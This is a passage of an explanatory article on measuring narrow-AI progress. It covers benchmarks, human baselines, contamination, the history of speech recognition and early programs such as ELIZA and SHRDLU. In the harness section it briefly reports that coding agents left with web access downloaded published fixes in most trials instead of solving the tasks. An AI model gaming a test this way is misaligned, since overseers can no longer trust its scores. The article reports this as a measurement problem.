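# Progress on Narrow AI Tasks and the Gap to General Intelligence

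## What makes a task narrow and how performance on it is scored

A narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) system is built or trained to do one task or a small family of tasks, such as transcribing speech, naming the object in a photograph or playing Go. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including ones the system was not prepared for. For most of the seventy years since AI research began, engineers built narrow systems and measured progress one task at a time. As of late 2026, general-purpose models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and code, do many tasks that once each required a separate system. Most of the record of progress still consists of scores on single tasks, which mean little unless the reader knows how they were produced.

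### Narrow systems and bounded tasks

The founders of the field in the 1950s and 1960s wanted human-like general intelligence, but until very recently every AI system in practical use was narrow, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). The paper counts a system as narrow if someone has to reprogram or reconfigure it to work well after a small change in its setting or specification. For example, a program that reads handwritten postcodes needs further work before it can read handwritten names. On this account, generality comes in degrees, and humans have more than other animals but probably less than the maximum.

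*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two origins of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that could serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, where the definition included learning to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created. Being able to do many things is different from being able to learn new ones, and definitions have continued to diverge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists eight in current use. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at human level, another to match a well-educated adult across the core areas of cognition,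 and a third to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, has its own family of tests. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

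Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the scheme classifies AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Virtuoso is the second-highest performance level, set at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scheme having only two categories of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five degrees instead. The objection has force because a model that translates, writes code and describes pictures but cannot steer a car fits neither category.

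A task is bounded when its designer fixes the inputs, permitted actions, rules and measure of success in advance. Go is a very clear example, with a 19-by-19 board, a list of legal moves and a counting rule that decides the winner. Narrow systems often work on bounded tasks, as AlphaGo did, but the two do not always go together. A general-purpose model taking a multiple-choice exam is a broad system working on a bounded task. A self-driving car is a narrow system, built only to drive, but its task is not bounded because nobody can list in advance everything it will encounter on the road.

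When a general-purpose model outperforms specialised systems on a benchmark, people often confuse the breadth of the model with the breadth of the task. The benchmark is just as narrow even if the model can do other things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the point that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the set is usually chosen by whoever makes the claim.

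### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One of the most influential came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran an annual challenge on a subset with 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images, then submitted answers for the same separate set of test images, which numbered 100,000 by 2014. The separation matters because a program that only memorised its training images would score perfectly on them and fail on any others.

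The scoring rule was "top-5 error". A program made five guesses for each image, and the organisers counted an error if none matched the image's one official label. Every scoring rule involves choices. Here the organisers allowed five guesses because a photograph could contain several objects, and they treated the official label as correct even when it was wrong, as it was for about 0.3% of the images in one sample. Speech researchers use word error rate, which divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. Some recent measures rate AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish.

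Researchers usually judge an error rate by comparing it with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. The human baseline for ImageNet depends on who is tested and how their answers are combined. The best-known figure, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that this annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with the help of 13 example pictures for every category. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% of the first annotator's images wrong and 5.8% of the second's, so it did worse than the first annotator but better than the second. On the 204 images that both people labelled, the human error rate falls to 2.4% if an image counts as correct when either of them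 got it right.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below 5.1%, but cautioned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The first annotator's errors support this caution, since most came from failing to tell similar categories apart or to remember the full list of categories. Fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 kinds of dog, caused about 37% of the errors, and forgetting that a category existed caused another 24%.

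Baselines have not become much more careful since. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images, and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one mentioned a time limit for the people tested. To see how much such details matter, they tested people on 960 items under four viewing conditions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question answered 66.9% correctly. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. Even the second score is not an upper limit on human ability, because nobody could zoom in on small details. Burnell and colleagues want a stricter standard, in which a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education works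 with the same instructions and tools as the machine.

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. To have it repair software, engineers wrap it in a harness, a program that connects the model to a test, supplies observations, memory and tools, and carries out the model's actions. The score then measures the model and harness together. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model alone to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator.

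Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, while six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of one another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most such comparisons lack. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the tasks, and so did rerunning the model with no change. Some pairings did show large effects, with one harness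 trailing by 8 to 9 points with one model and leading a rival by 14 with another.

Together, the two papers make a good case for disclosing the harness and a weaker one for ranking it above the model. Ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified have been known to differ by 6 points, so part of Zhang and colleagues' 9.5-point gap is probably real, but Liu and Han give no reason to expect it to carry over to another model. Harness settings can also invalidate results. Liu and Han's early runs left web access open, and the agents downloaded the published repair in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

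### Relative gains, absolute gains and averages

Suppose one system's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and another's from 2% to 1%. Both have halved their errors, so the relative gain is the same, but the absolute gains are 5 percentage points and 1 percentage point. Over 1,000 items, the first system makes 50 fewer mistakes and the second makes 10 fewer.

If a person checks each answer separately, cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% is worth more than cutting it from 2% to 1%, because it saves 50 corrections per 1,000 answers instead of 10. The second improvement is worth more in a job of 100 steps where any single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, going from 10% to 5% per step raises the share of jobs finished without error from almost zero to 0.6%, while going from 2% to 1% raises it from 13% to 37%. Late progress on a benchmark can therefore look tiny on a chart and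 still determine whether the system is usable.

Progress on a benchmark can be measured as an absolute or a relative drop in error. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists ImageNet's winning error rates, which fell from 28.2% to 16.4% between 2010 and 2012 and from 3.57% to 2.25% between 2015 and 2017. The earlier drop is about nine times as large in percentage points, but the relative drops are close, at 42% and 37%.

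An average also gives every mistake the same weight. For example, two systems might each sort the same 10,000 parcels, ten of which contain leaking batteries. System A sends 100 ordinary parcels to the wrong bay but catches all ten batteries, for an accuracy of 99.0%. System B misdirects only 40 ordinary parcels but misses every battery, for an accuracy of 99.5%. If a misdirected parcel costs $5 and a missed battery causes a $20,000 fire, B's mistakes cost $200,200 and A's cost $500, even though B has the higher accuracy. A small test could miss this difference, since a random sample of 500 parcels would contain an average of only 0.5 leaking batteries.

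Accuracy on ImageNet varies widely by category. Taking the best result any program had achieved by 2014 for each category, the average accuracy was 94.6%. Accuracy was 100% for 121 of the 1,000 categories and 59.0% for the hardest. The difficult categories included ordinary things such as hooks, water bottles and velvet.

### Saturation, contamination and distribution shift

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If two models answer 99.0% and 99.2% of 500 questions correctly, they differ by one question. ImageNet's organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks now often saturate within two years of release.

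In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation across 60 language benchmarks. They divide the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count depends on a debatable choice to replace the number of questions with its square root, which is meant to stop very large tests from dominating. For example, a 10,000-question test on which the first model scores 90% and the fifth 88% is treated as having 100 questions, so it gets an index of about 0.8 and counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full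 number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same one of the five saturation grades, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

Saturation is good news when a test is sound and covers the skill it names, because the many systems scoring near the top have then mastered that skill. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the leading models have similar scores well below the ceiling and a new method may still separate them.

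A worse cause of high scores is contamination, which occurs when test items leak into a system's training data, so that it can recall answers instead of working them out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several routes, including benchmark files swept up from the web, blog posts that discuss the solutions, and developers who add the items on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some models showed signs of contamination when, given a few items from a benchmark, they wrote out other complete test questions, with options and answers, that were not in the input. It proposes recomputing the score with every leaked item marked wrong. If a model answered 90 of 100 items correctly and 20 of those 90 were leaked, its score would drop to 70. That figure is best read as a lower bound, since the model might have solved some of the 20 without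 recalling the answers.

Replacing a leaked test helps, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that the most capable models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Private benchmarks keep their test items secret to prevent leaks, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between them and public benchmarks. Their sample included only four private benchmarks, so this evidence is weak.

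Even a clean test on which scores can still improve covers only the situations its designer collected. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. The ImageNet study hints at its effect. Of GoogLeNet's errors in the sample of 1,500 images, 13 were on photographs with a colour or contrast filter, and about 6 were on depictions such as drawings, plush toys and statues. The study attributed none of the human annotator's errors to either cause. These pictures were a small part of the ordinary test set, so they barely affected the average. If the same program were used in an app whose users filter every photograph, filtered images would become the usual case, but the published error rate would not change.

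Judging a record of machine progress requires knowing three things. The first is what the designer fixed in advance, such as the vocabulary, the race track, the lighting or the list of permitted moves. The second is what the score measured and which people the machine was compared with. The third is how the machine performed outside the test, for example on a noisy telephone line, on an unfamiliar street or in a stranger's kitchen.

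## Speech recognition from ten digits to open conversation

Speech recognition is the task of turning speech into text. Measured progress began in 1952 with a circuit that could tell ten spoken digits apart, and systems now transcribe meetings and phone calls in dozens of languages. Reported accuracy was above 90% in 1952 and is above 90% today, but the figure now covers conversation rather than just digits.

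### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by comparing it with a reference transcript made by people. A program lines up the two in the way that gives the fewest errors. The word error rate is the total number of wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and added words (insertions), divided by the number of words spoken.

Suppose a caller says "please do not call me at home on Tuesday morning" and the machine writes "please do call me at my home on Thursday morning". The machine deleted "not", inserted "my" and substituted "Thursday" for "Tuesday". That makes three errors in ten spoken words, a word error rate of 30%. Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%. Every error counts equally, even though the added "my" is harmless and the missing "not" reverses the request.

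### Digits and restricted sentences

*Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Biddulph, Balashek and Davis, 1952) described a Bell Labs circuit, later known as Audrey, that recognised the ten digits in telephone-quality speech. The circuit split the voice into two frequency bands, below and above 900 cycles per second, and counted how often the signal crossed zero in each. These counts gave the main frequency in each band. Plotting one frequency against the other produced a characteristic pattern for each digit, which the circuit compared with ten stored patterns. It was 97 to 99% accurate for a single speaker, but an engineer had to analyse each new speaker's voice and adjust the circuit before it could be used.

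In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a much harder target, a system that accepted connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% semantic errors (requests that the system got wrong). The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department funded a five-year programme to meet it. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems that Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built towards this target. The first, Hearsay-I (1972), got 45% of words wrong on average across several tasks, but only 7% on spoken chess moves, for which its builders had trained it carefully.

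The group's Harpy system met the target in 1976. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, it had a word error rate of 3% and a semantic error rate of 5%. Its builders had compiled the task's grammar and pronunciations into one network, where each path was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence. Harpy searched for the path that best matched the sound, and kept the search fast by dropping all but the near-best candidates. A sentence outside the grammar had no path, so Harpy could not transcribe it correctly even if it was spoken clearly. Harpy also depended on sound templates fitted to the speaker. On strings of digits, its error rate was 2%, rising to 7% with templates shared across 20 people and as high as 11% over the telephone.

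Reddy described the programme as one of the few cases in which a five-year prediction in AI came true on time and within budget. The prediction was precise and included from the start the restrictions that made it achievable.

### Hidden Markov models

The hidden Markov model, the method that later took speech recognition beyond fixed grammars, had already appeared in 1974 in Dragon, another Carnegie Mellon system. The model treats speech as the output of a process that moves step by step through a chain of states. Dragon was more accurate than Hearsay-I but 5 to 10 times slower.

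The recogniser cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and describes each slice by the energy in a few dozen frequency bands. A pronouncing dictionary lists each word as a sequence of speech sounds, and the model usually divides each sound into three states, for its beginning, middle and end. From one slice to the next, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the following one, each with a set probability, so the same model can fit a word spoken quickly or slowly. Each state also has its own probabilities of producing different kinds of slice. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser observes only the sound, and the model is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current one.

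These probabilities give P(A | W), the probability of the audio A if the speaker said the words W. A separate language model gives P(W), the probability of the words themselves. For decades the usual choice was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two before it. The recogniser picks the word sequence with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

For example, suppose a sound after "credit" fits "car" twice as well as "card", but the language model assigns "card" 500 times the probability of "car" in that position. Combining the two makes "card" 250 times more likely than "car".

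Checking every route through the states would take far too long, since one second of speech has 100 slices and just two choices at each would allow 2^100 routes. The recogniser instead works from left to right and keeps only the best route into each state. It can discard the worse routes because everything that follows depends only on the state, not on how the process got there. The work then grows in proportion to the number of states.

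The probabilities come from transcribed recordings. A training program starts with rough values, works out which states probably produced each slice, re-estimates the values from that assignment, and repeats. Engineers no longer had to set a pattern by hand for each word or voice, and more recordings generally improved the estimates.

### Harder tests and a comparison with people

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run common tests for speech researchers since 1987. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account by NIST staff, explains that programme managers set harder tasks whenever substantial progress was evident. An early task, Resource Management, used a 1,000-word vocabulary and consisted of queries to a naval database, read aloud. The lowest error rate on it fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years. Sentences read from the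 Wall Street Journal followed, then radio and television news, where the best error rate halved from 27% in a 1995 pilot to 13.5% in 1998. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* series added speech from meetings between 2002 and 2009.

The best-known of these materials is Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. According to *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010), it contains about 2,430 conversations averaging six minutes, with over 500 speakers from every major dialect of American English. Conversation proved far harder to recognize than read speech. *Learning string edit distance* notes that in the summer of 1996 the same technology had a word error rate under 5% on read speech and above 45% on Switchboard.

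*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) gathered the lowest published error rates for people and machines on six collections of speech. The table gives its main figures, with two recording conditions for business news.

| Speech | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (strings with any error) | 0.009% | 0.72% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 1.6% | 5% |
| 1,000-word vocabulary without helpful grammar | 2% | 17% |
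| Business news read into a close microphone | about 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news read into a cheap microphone | 0.8% | about 24% |
| Switchboard conversations | 4% | 43% |
| Finding 20 keywords in Switchboard (keywords missed) | 7.4% | 31.1% |

The test conditions helped both the machines and the people. Each machine score came from a separate recogniser tuned for that material. The people could often replay the recordings, and the business news figure comes from a majority vote among three listeners. In the keyword task, they judged short clips instead of listening through whole conversations. For letters and the 1,000-word vocabulary, people and machines were tested on different recordings. But the gaps are tenfold or more in several rows, so none of this changes the general result that machines were much worse.

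Lippmann also reports an experiment that isolates the effect of speaking style. Volunteers held spontaneous telephone conversations and later read out transcripts of what they had said. A recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the original conversations and 28.8% in the readings. The words and voices were the same, so vocabulary could not explain the difference. People in conversation slur and shorten words, break off and start again, and the models of the time were bad at recognising such speech.

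### Neural networks

Progress on Switchboard was slow for a while after 2000. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) lists error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% for IBM's system in 2015. The test conversations changed over the period, so these figures show the rate of improvement only roughly. Most of the drop between 2004 and 2015 followed the arrival of deep neural networks, which learn layers of increasingly complex patterns from data.

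Engineers first added neural networks to the existing design. They used one to estimate which state each slice of sound belonged to, but kept the hidden Markov model to line up the states with the words. Other networks replaced the trigram language model and could use much more of the preceding conversation. In one of Microsoft's 2016 systems, this second change alone cut the Switchboard error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%.

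End-to-end models go further and use a single network to map sound directly to text, with no separate pronouncing dictionary or hidden Markov model. An early example was *Deep Speech* (2014), whose error rate on a NIST test of telephone conversations fell from 25.9% to 16.0% when its training data increased from 300 to 2,300 hours of speech. By 2021 this approach needed less data. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021), a combination of several end-to-end models trained on 300 hours of speech had an error rate of 5.0% on the Switchboard part of that test. The system still used separate language models, which cut errors by 16 to 30%.

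### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016 a Microsoft team announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) that its recogniser had reached human parity on conversational speech. The team used a test that NIST had assembled in 2000, which has two parts, Switchboard and CallHome. The CallHome part consists of calls between friends and relatives. The machine's error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, while professional transcribers got 5.9% and 11.3%. The differences were not statistically significant.

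The comparison between machine and human depended on the human error rate. Researchers had long cited a rate of 4% on Switchboard, but Xiong and colleagues could trace it only to a "personal communication". They made a new estimate from professionals' routine work by adding the test recordings to the weekly workload of Microsoft's transcription contractor without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. Like the machine, the transcribers heard short, separate clips rather than whole conversations.

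IBM researchers doubted that this was the best people could do. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three transcribers with good records on earlier projects, taught them the reference transcripts' conventions and had a fourth check their work. The best transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, lower than those Microsoft had measured for people. Comparing it with their best transcriber, Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was close on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

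Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied for Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They pointed out that IBM had used scores on the test itself to pick the best transcriber, and that the transcribers may have done better on CallHome because they could hear entire conversations. They also asked where to stop improving the human score, since more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do better still. In August 2017 a new Microsoft system reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, equal to IBM's human estimate. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) wrote that human performance falls within a range that depends on effort. However, they evaluated the new system only on Switchboard, and people had a larger lead on CallHome.

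Both sides were partly right, because they were measuring different things. The 2016 experiment is good evidence that a machine could match routine commercial transcription of these recordings, but poor evidence that it could match people transcribing carefully, and IBM's result is evidence against that. The journal version of the Microsoft paper had a more modest title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and described the human figure as one for "commercial bulk transcription".

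Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the test appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, so a recogniser might do well by having learned those particular voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked Microsoft's results and found that the machine's error rate was 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the voices, showed almost the same gap, at 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. With only four new speakers, though, the comparison cannot rule out a small advantage from familiar voices.

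Equal average error rates can also hide different kinds of mistakes. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) re-examined Microsoft's transcripts and found that people tended to leave words out, while the machine tended to replace them with wrong ones. On CallHome, the machine made 49% fewer deletions than people but was 80% more likely to get content words such as nouns and verbs wrong in this way. These differences are hard to see in individual sentences. When Stolcke and Droppo showed conference visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, the visitors identified the human one in only 53% of 353 attempts.

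By 2021 Tüske and colleagues had cut the machine error rate to 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, matching IBM's best human transcriber even on CallHome, the harder part. They gave three reasons for caution about the Switchboard result: the shared speakers, their use of the test to choose some of the system's settings, and a possibly inflated estimate of human error.

### Errors in the answer key

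Conversation has no official script, so people have to write the reference transcripts, and they sometimes mishear. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check the Switchboard references against the audio. Most of the corrections involved contractions, because a NIST conversion program had expanded every one, changing "I'm" to "I am" even when the speaker had said "I'm". After these corrections and some changes to the scoring rules, the error rate of the 2021 IBM system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, which means that nearly half of its apparent errors had come from the references and scoring rules.

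A flaw of this size matters because the disputed scores differ by less than one percentage point. The scores debated in 2016 and 2017 were 5.1%, 5.5%, 5.8% and 5.9%, and all were measured with the faulty references. The corrections would have lowered the human scores too, by an unknown amount, so the new machine score of 2.3% can't be compared directly with the old human score of 5.1%.

Faria and colleagues therefore ran a new comparison. They sent the recordings to commercial transcription services and scored the results against the corrected references. The two best human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% and charged $2.75 and $1.25 a minute. Microsoft's automatic service had an error rate of 4.5% and charged about three cents a minute. IBM's research system had the lowest error rate, 2.3%, although it was given hand-marked start and end times for each utterance. While correcting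 the references, the linguist could consult the human services' transcripts but no machine output, so any remaining bias probably favours people. By 2022, then, the best machine was more accurate than paid human transcription on Switchboard, though the comparison did not include a human team as careful as IBM's.

### What 97% meant in 1952 and 95% in 2017

Microsoft's 2017 system had a harder task than Audrey, although its accuracy was lower, at roughly 95% compared with at least 97%. Audrey only had to recognise ten digits, spoken to it by one person at a time after an engineer had adjusted it. Microsoft's system transcribed 40 Switchboard speakers talking to each other, with a vocabulary of 165,000 words and no list of permitted sentences. It adapted to each voice automatically, although most of those voices were in its training data.

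Perplexity is a better measure of difficulty than vocabulary size. It is roughly the average number of words the recogniser still has to choose between after its language model has ruled out the unlikely ones. The perplexity is 10 for digits in random order, and it was between about 35 and 45 for the language models in Microsoft's 2017 system on the Switchboard test. By this measure, predicting the next word in a conversation is only about four times as hard as predicting the next digit. The experiment with conversations read aloud suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the sound.

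Results on digit recognition show the progress more directly. Audrey got 1 to 3% of single digits wrong after it was adjusted to the speaker's voice. By 1994 a hidden Markov model made an error in only 0.72% of strings of up to seven digits, spoken by people who were not in its training data.

### Speech recognition in 2026

Researchers now compare systems across many kinds of speech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which covered 86 systems and 12 test collections by 27 March 2026. The lowest average error rates on that date were 5.42% for short English clips, 7.32% for long English recordings and 2.67% for five other European languages.

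These figures do not show that machines understand Italian better than English, because the tests in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese consist entirely of people reading aloud, while the English ones include meetings, podcasts and company earnings calls. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives a lower figure of around 4.4% for the top systems on the leaderboard. The leading system had an error rate of around 2% on read speech and between 5 and 12% on spontaneous speech. The gap between the two is much smaller in percentage points than it was in NIST's tests in the 1990s, but spontaneous speech still produces several times as many errors.

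A system's average error rate on standard collections can understate its errors for a particular group of speakers. Harrington and colleagues tested the CrisperWhisper system on thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard British accents. The recordings were good quality, with one speaker at a time in a quiet room. Errors made up around 10% of the transcripts, compared with CrisperWhisper's average of 6.67% on the leaderboard. The usual scoring would probably have given a higher figure, because the study counted a misheard phrase as one error even if it was several words long. In 69 places, the researchers could not make out the speech. The system produced words for 57 of them and left no sign that anything was missing in the other 12.

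Accent also affects recognition accuracy in American English. Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study of leading systems in which the average error rate was more than 80% higher for Black speakers than for white speakers.

When people talk over one another, a useful transcript also has to record who said what. Telephone tests such as Switchboard avoid most of this problem by recording each speaker on a separate channel. NIST tested "who said what" on news broadcasts and telephone calls in 2003, and added matching words to speakers to its meeting tests in 2007. The Open ASR Leaderboard reports only word error rate and speed, so a system could rank highly there and still credit words to the wrong speaker.

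The leaderboard also omits most of the world's languages. It tests only English and the five other European languages, while Meta's Omnilingual model handles 1,676. It has no test for a language with few transcribed recordings, such as Bambara, which millions of people speak in Mali. Covering more languages also seems to make a model less accurate. NVIDIA's Canary 1B handles four languages and has an English error rate of 6.50%, while its successor handles 25 and has an error rate of 7.15%.

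### Transcription and understanding

Even a perfect transcript shows only that a system found the right words, which people can do without understanding what is said. In one experiment that Lippmann describes, listeners heard nonsense sentences, made by putting random words into a fixed frame, and got only 2% of those words wrong. The sentences had no meaning, so the listeners must have relied on the sounds and their knowledge of English words.

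Conversely, people who follow a conversation can still make errors when transcribing it. The transcribers in the study by Mansfield and colleagues often left out words such as "uh" and "uh-huh". "Uh" usually signals that the speaker wants to continue, while "uh-huh" signals that the other person should go on. Listeners respond to these signals without necessarily noticing the words. Microsoft's 2016 system did transcribe them, but its most common substitution error was confusing the two.

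Knowledge of meaning can help with transcription when a sound fits two words and only one makes sense. But word error rate does not show whether a system has such knowledge, or whether its errors matter. One substitution in the British study turned "gum" into "gun". In a police interview, that error could matter much more than writing "a" for "the", but the two would count the same. For other purposes, a faulty transcript is good enough. In NIST's 1998 tests, a program that searched for news stories on a given topic scored 0.567 on a standard scale of retrieval quality when it used perfect transcripts, and 0.508 when it used a recogniser's output.

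ARPA's programme measured semantic errors, but only within a task whose designers had defined every acceptable request. Many of the leading recognisers of 2026 use a large language model to write out the words, and such a model may well be able to answer questions about what it has transcribed. Its word error rate would be the same whether or not it could, so finding out requires tests of meaning.

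## Language understanding from restricted subjects to general models

AI researchers test language understanding by checking whether a system can use the information in a text, for example to answer a question, carry out an instruction or work out what follows. The first programs that seemed to do this appeared in the 1960s. They took typed input, which avoided speech recognition, and worked only with fixed patterns or a restricted subject. By 2026 a single model could answer questions on almost any subject, but researchers still disagree about whether it understands the questions.

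### ELIZA

In 1965 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT introduced ELIZA, a conversation program best known for imitating a psychotherapist. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program searches each sentence for keywords. A keyword triggers a decomposition rule, which splits the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from those parts. For example, one decomposition rule looks for "you", some other words and then "me". A reassembly rule puts the middle words into "What makes you think I … you", so "you hate me" produces "What makes you think I hate you".

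In ELIZA's best-known transcript, which *Eliza, Part 1* (2011) reprints, a young woman typed that "my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA had no information about boyfriends and simply repeated her sentence with the pronouns swapped. The role of therapist suited the program because a therapist can respond to almost any remark by repeating it or asking about it.

Klinger's *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing* (1975) compared ELIZA with STUDENT, another 1960s program, which solved algebra problems written in English. STUDENT turned the sentences of a problem into equations, so its answers depended on the information in those sentences. ELIZA discarded most of the information in what people typed, and its replies served mainly to keep them talking. People still thought it understood them. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the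 program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

### SHRDLU

Terry Winograd, also at MIT, took a different approach with SHRDLU, a program that had detailed knowledge of one small subject. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (Winograd, 1971) describes a simulated robot hand on a screen, with a table, a box, and coloured blocks and pyramids. Users typed commands and questions in English, using a vocabulary of about 200 words, and SHRDLU responded within 5 to 20 seconds.

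Winograd's sample dialogue begins with the command "Pick up a big red block." SHRDLU first works out the grammar. The sentence starts with a verb, so it is probably a command. The dictionary lists "pick" as a verb that can combine with a word such as "up", and "pick up" as needing one object. The next word, "a", begins a noun group and shows that it is singular. "Big" and "red" are adjectives, and "block" is a singular noun, which agrees with "a". The sentence ends there and is grammatically complete.

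The program then turns the sentence into the goal of picking up something that fits the description "big, red and a block". If the command had used "the" instead of "a", SHRDLU would have identified the object first and put its label into the goal. Because the command used "a", SHRDLU keeps the description in the goal and lets the planning program choose a convenient object, preferably one with nothing on top.

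In this scene a green block was sitting on the big red one, so the goal led to a series of smaller goals:

1. To pick up the red block, grasp it and raise the hand.
2. To grasp the red block, first clear its top.
3. To clear its top, put the green block on the table.
4. To put the green block on the table, find a large enough space, grasp the block, move it there and let go.
5. Once the red block is clear, move the hand to the centre of its top, grasp it and raise the hand.

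The program for grasping called itself, because grasping the red block required grasping the green one first. SHRDLU worked out the whole plan before moving anything. If a step failed, it could back up and try another way, such as putting the green block somewhere else. Once the plan was complete, it moved the simulated hand and typed "OK".

SHRDLU also kept a record of its main goals and the reason for each. When a user asked why it had moved an object, it named the goal that the move served, such as clearing off a cube. If the user kept asking "why", it eventually reached the original command and answered, "Because you asked me to." Unlike ELIZA's replies, these answers depended on what had happened in the scene.

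### Why SHRDLU stayed among its blocks

SHRDLU started with complete information about the size, shape, colour and position of every object. Winograd also simplified the physics. Objects could not rotate, and each rested on a single support, so the program could not represent a bridge standing on two blocks.

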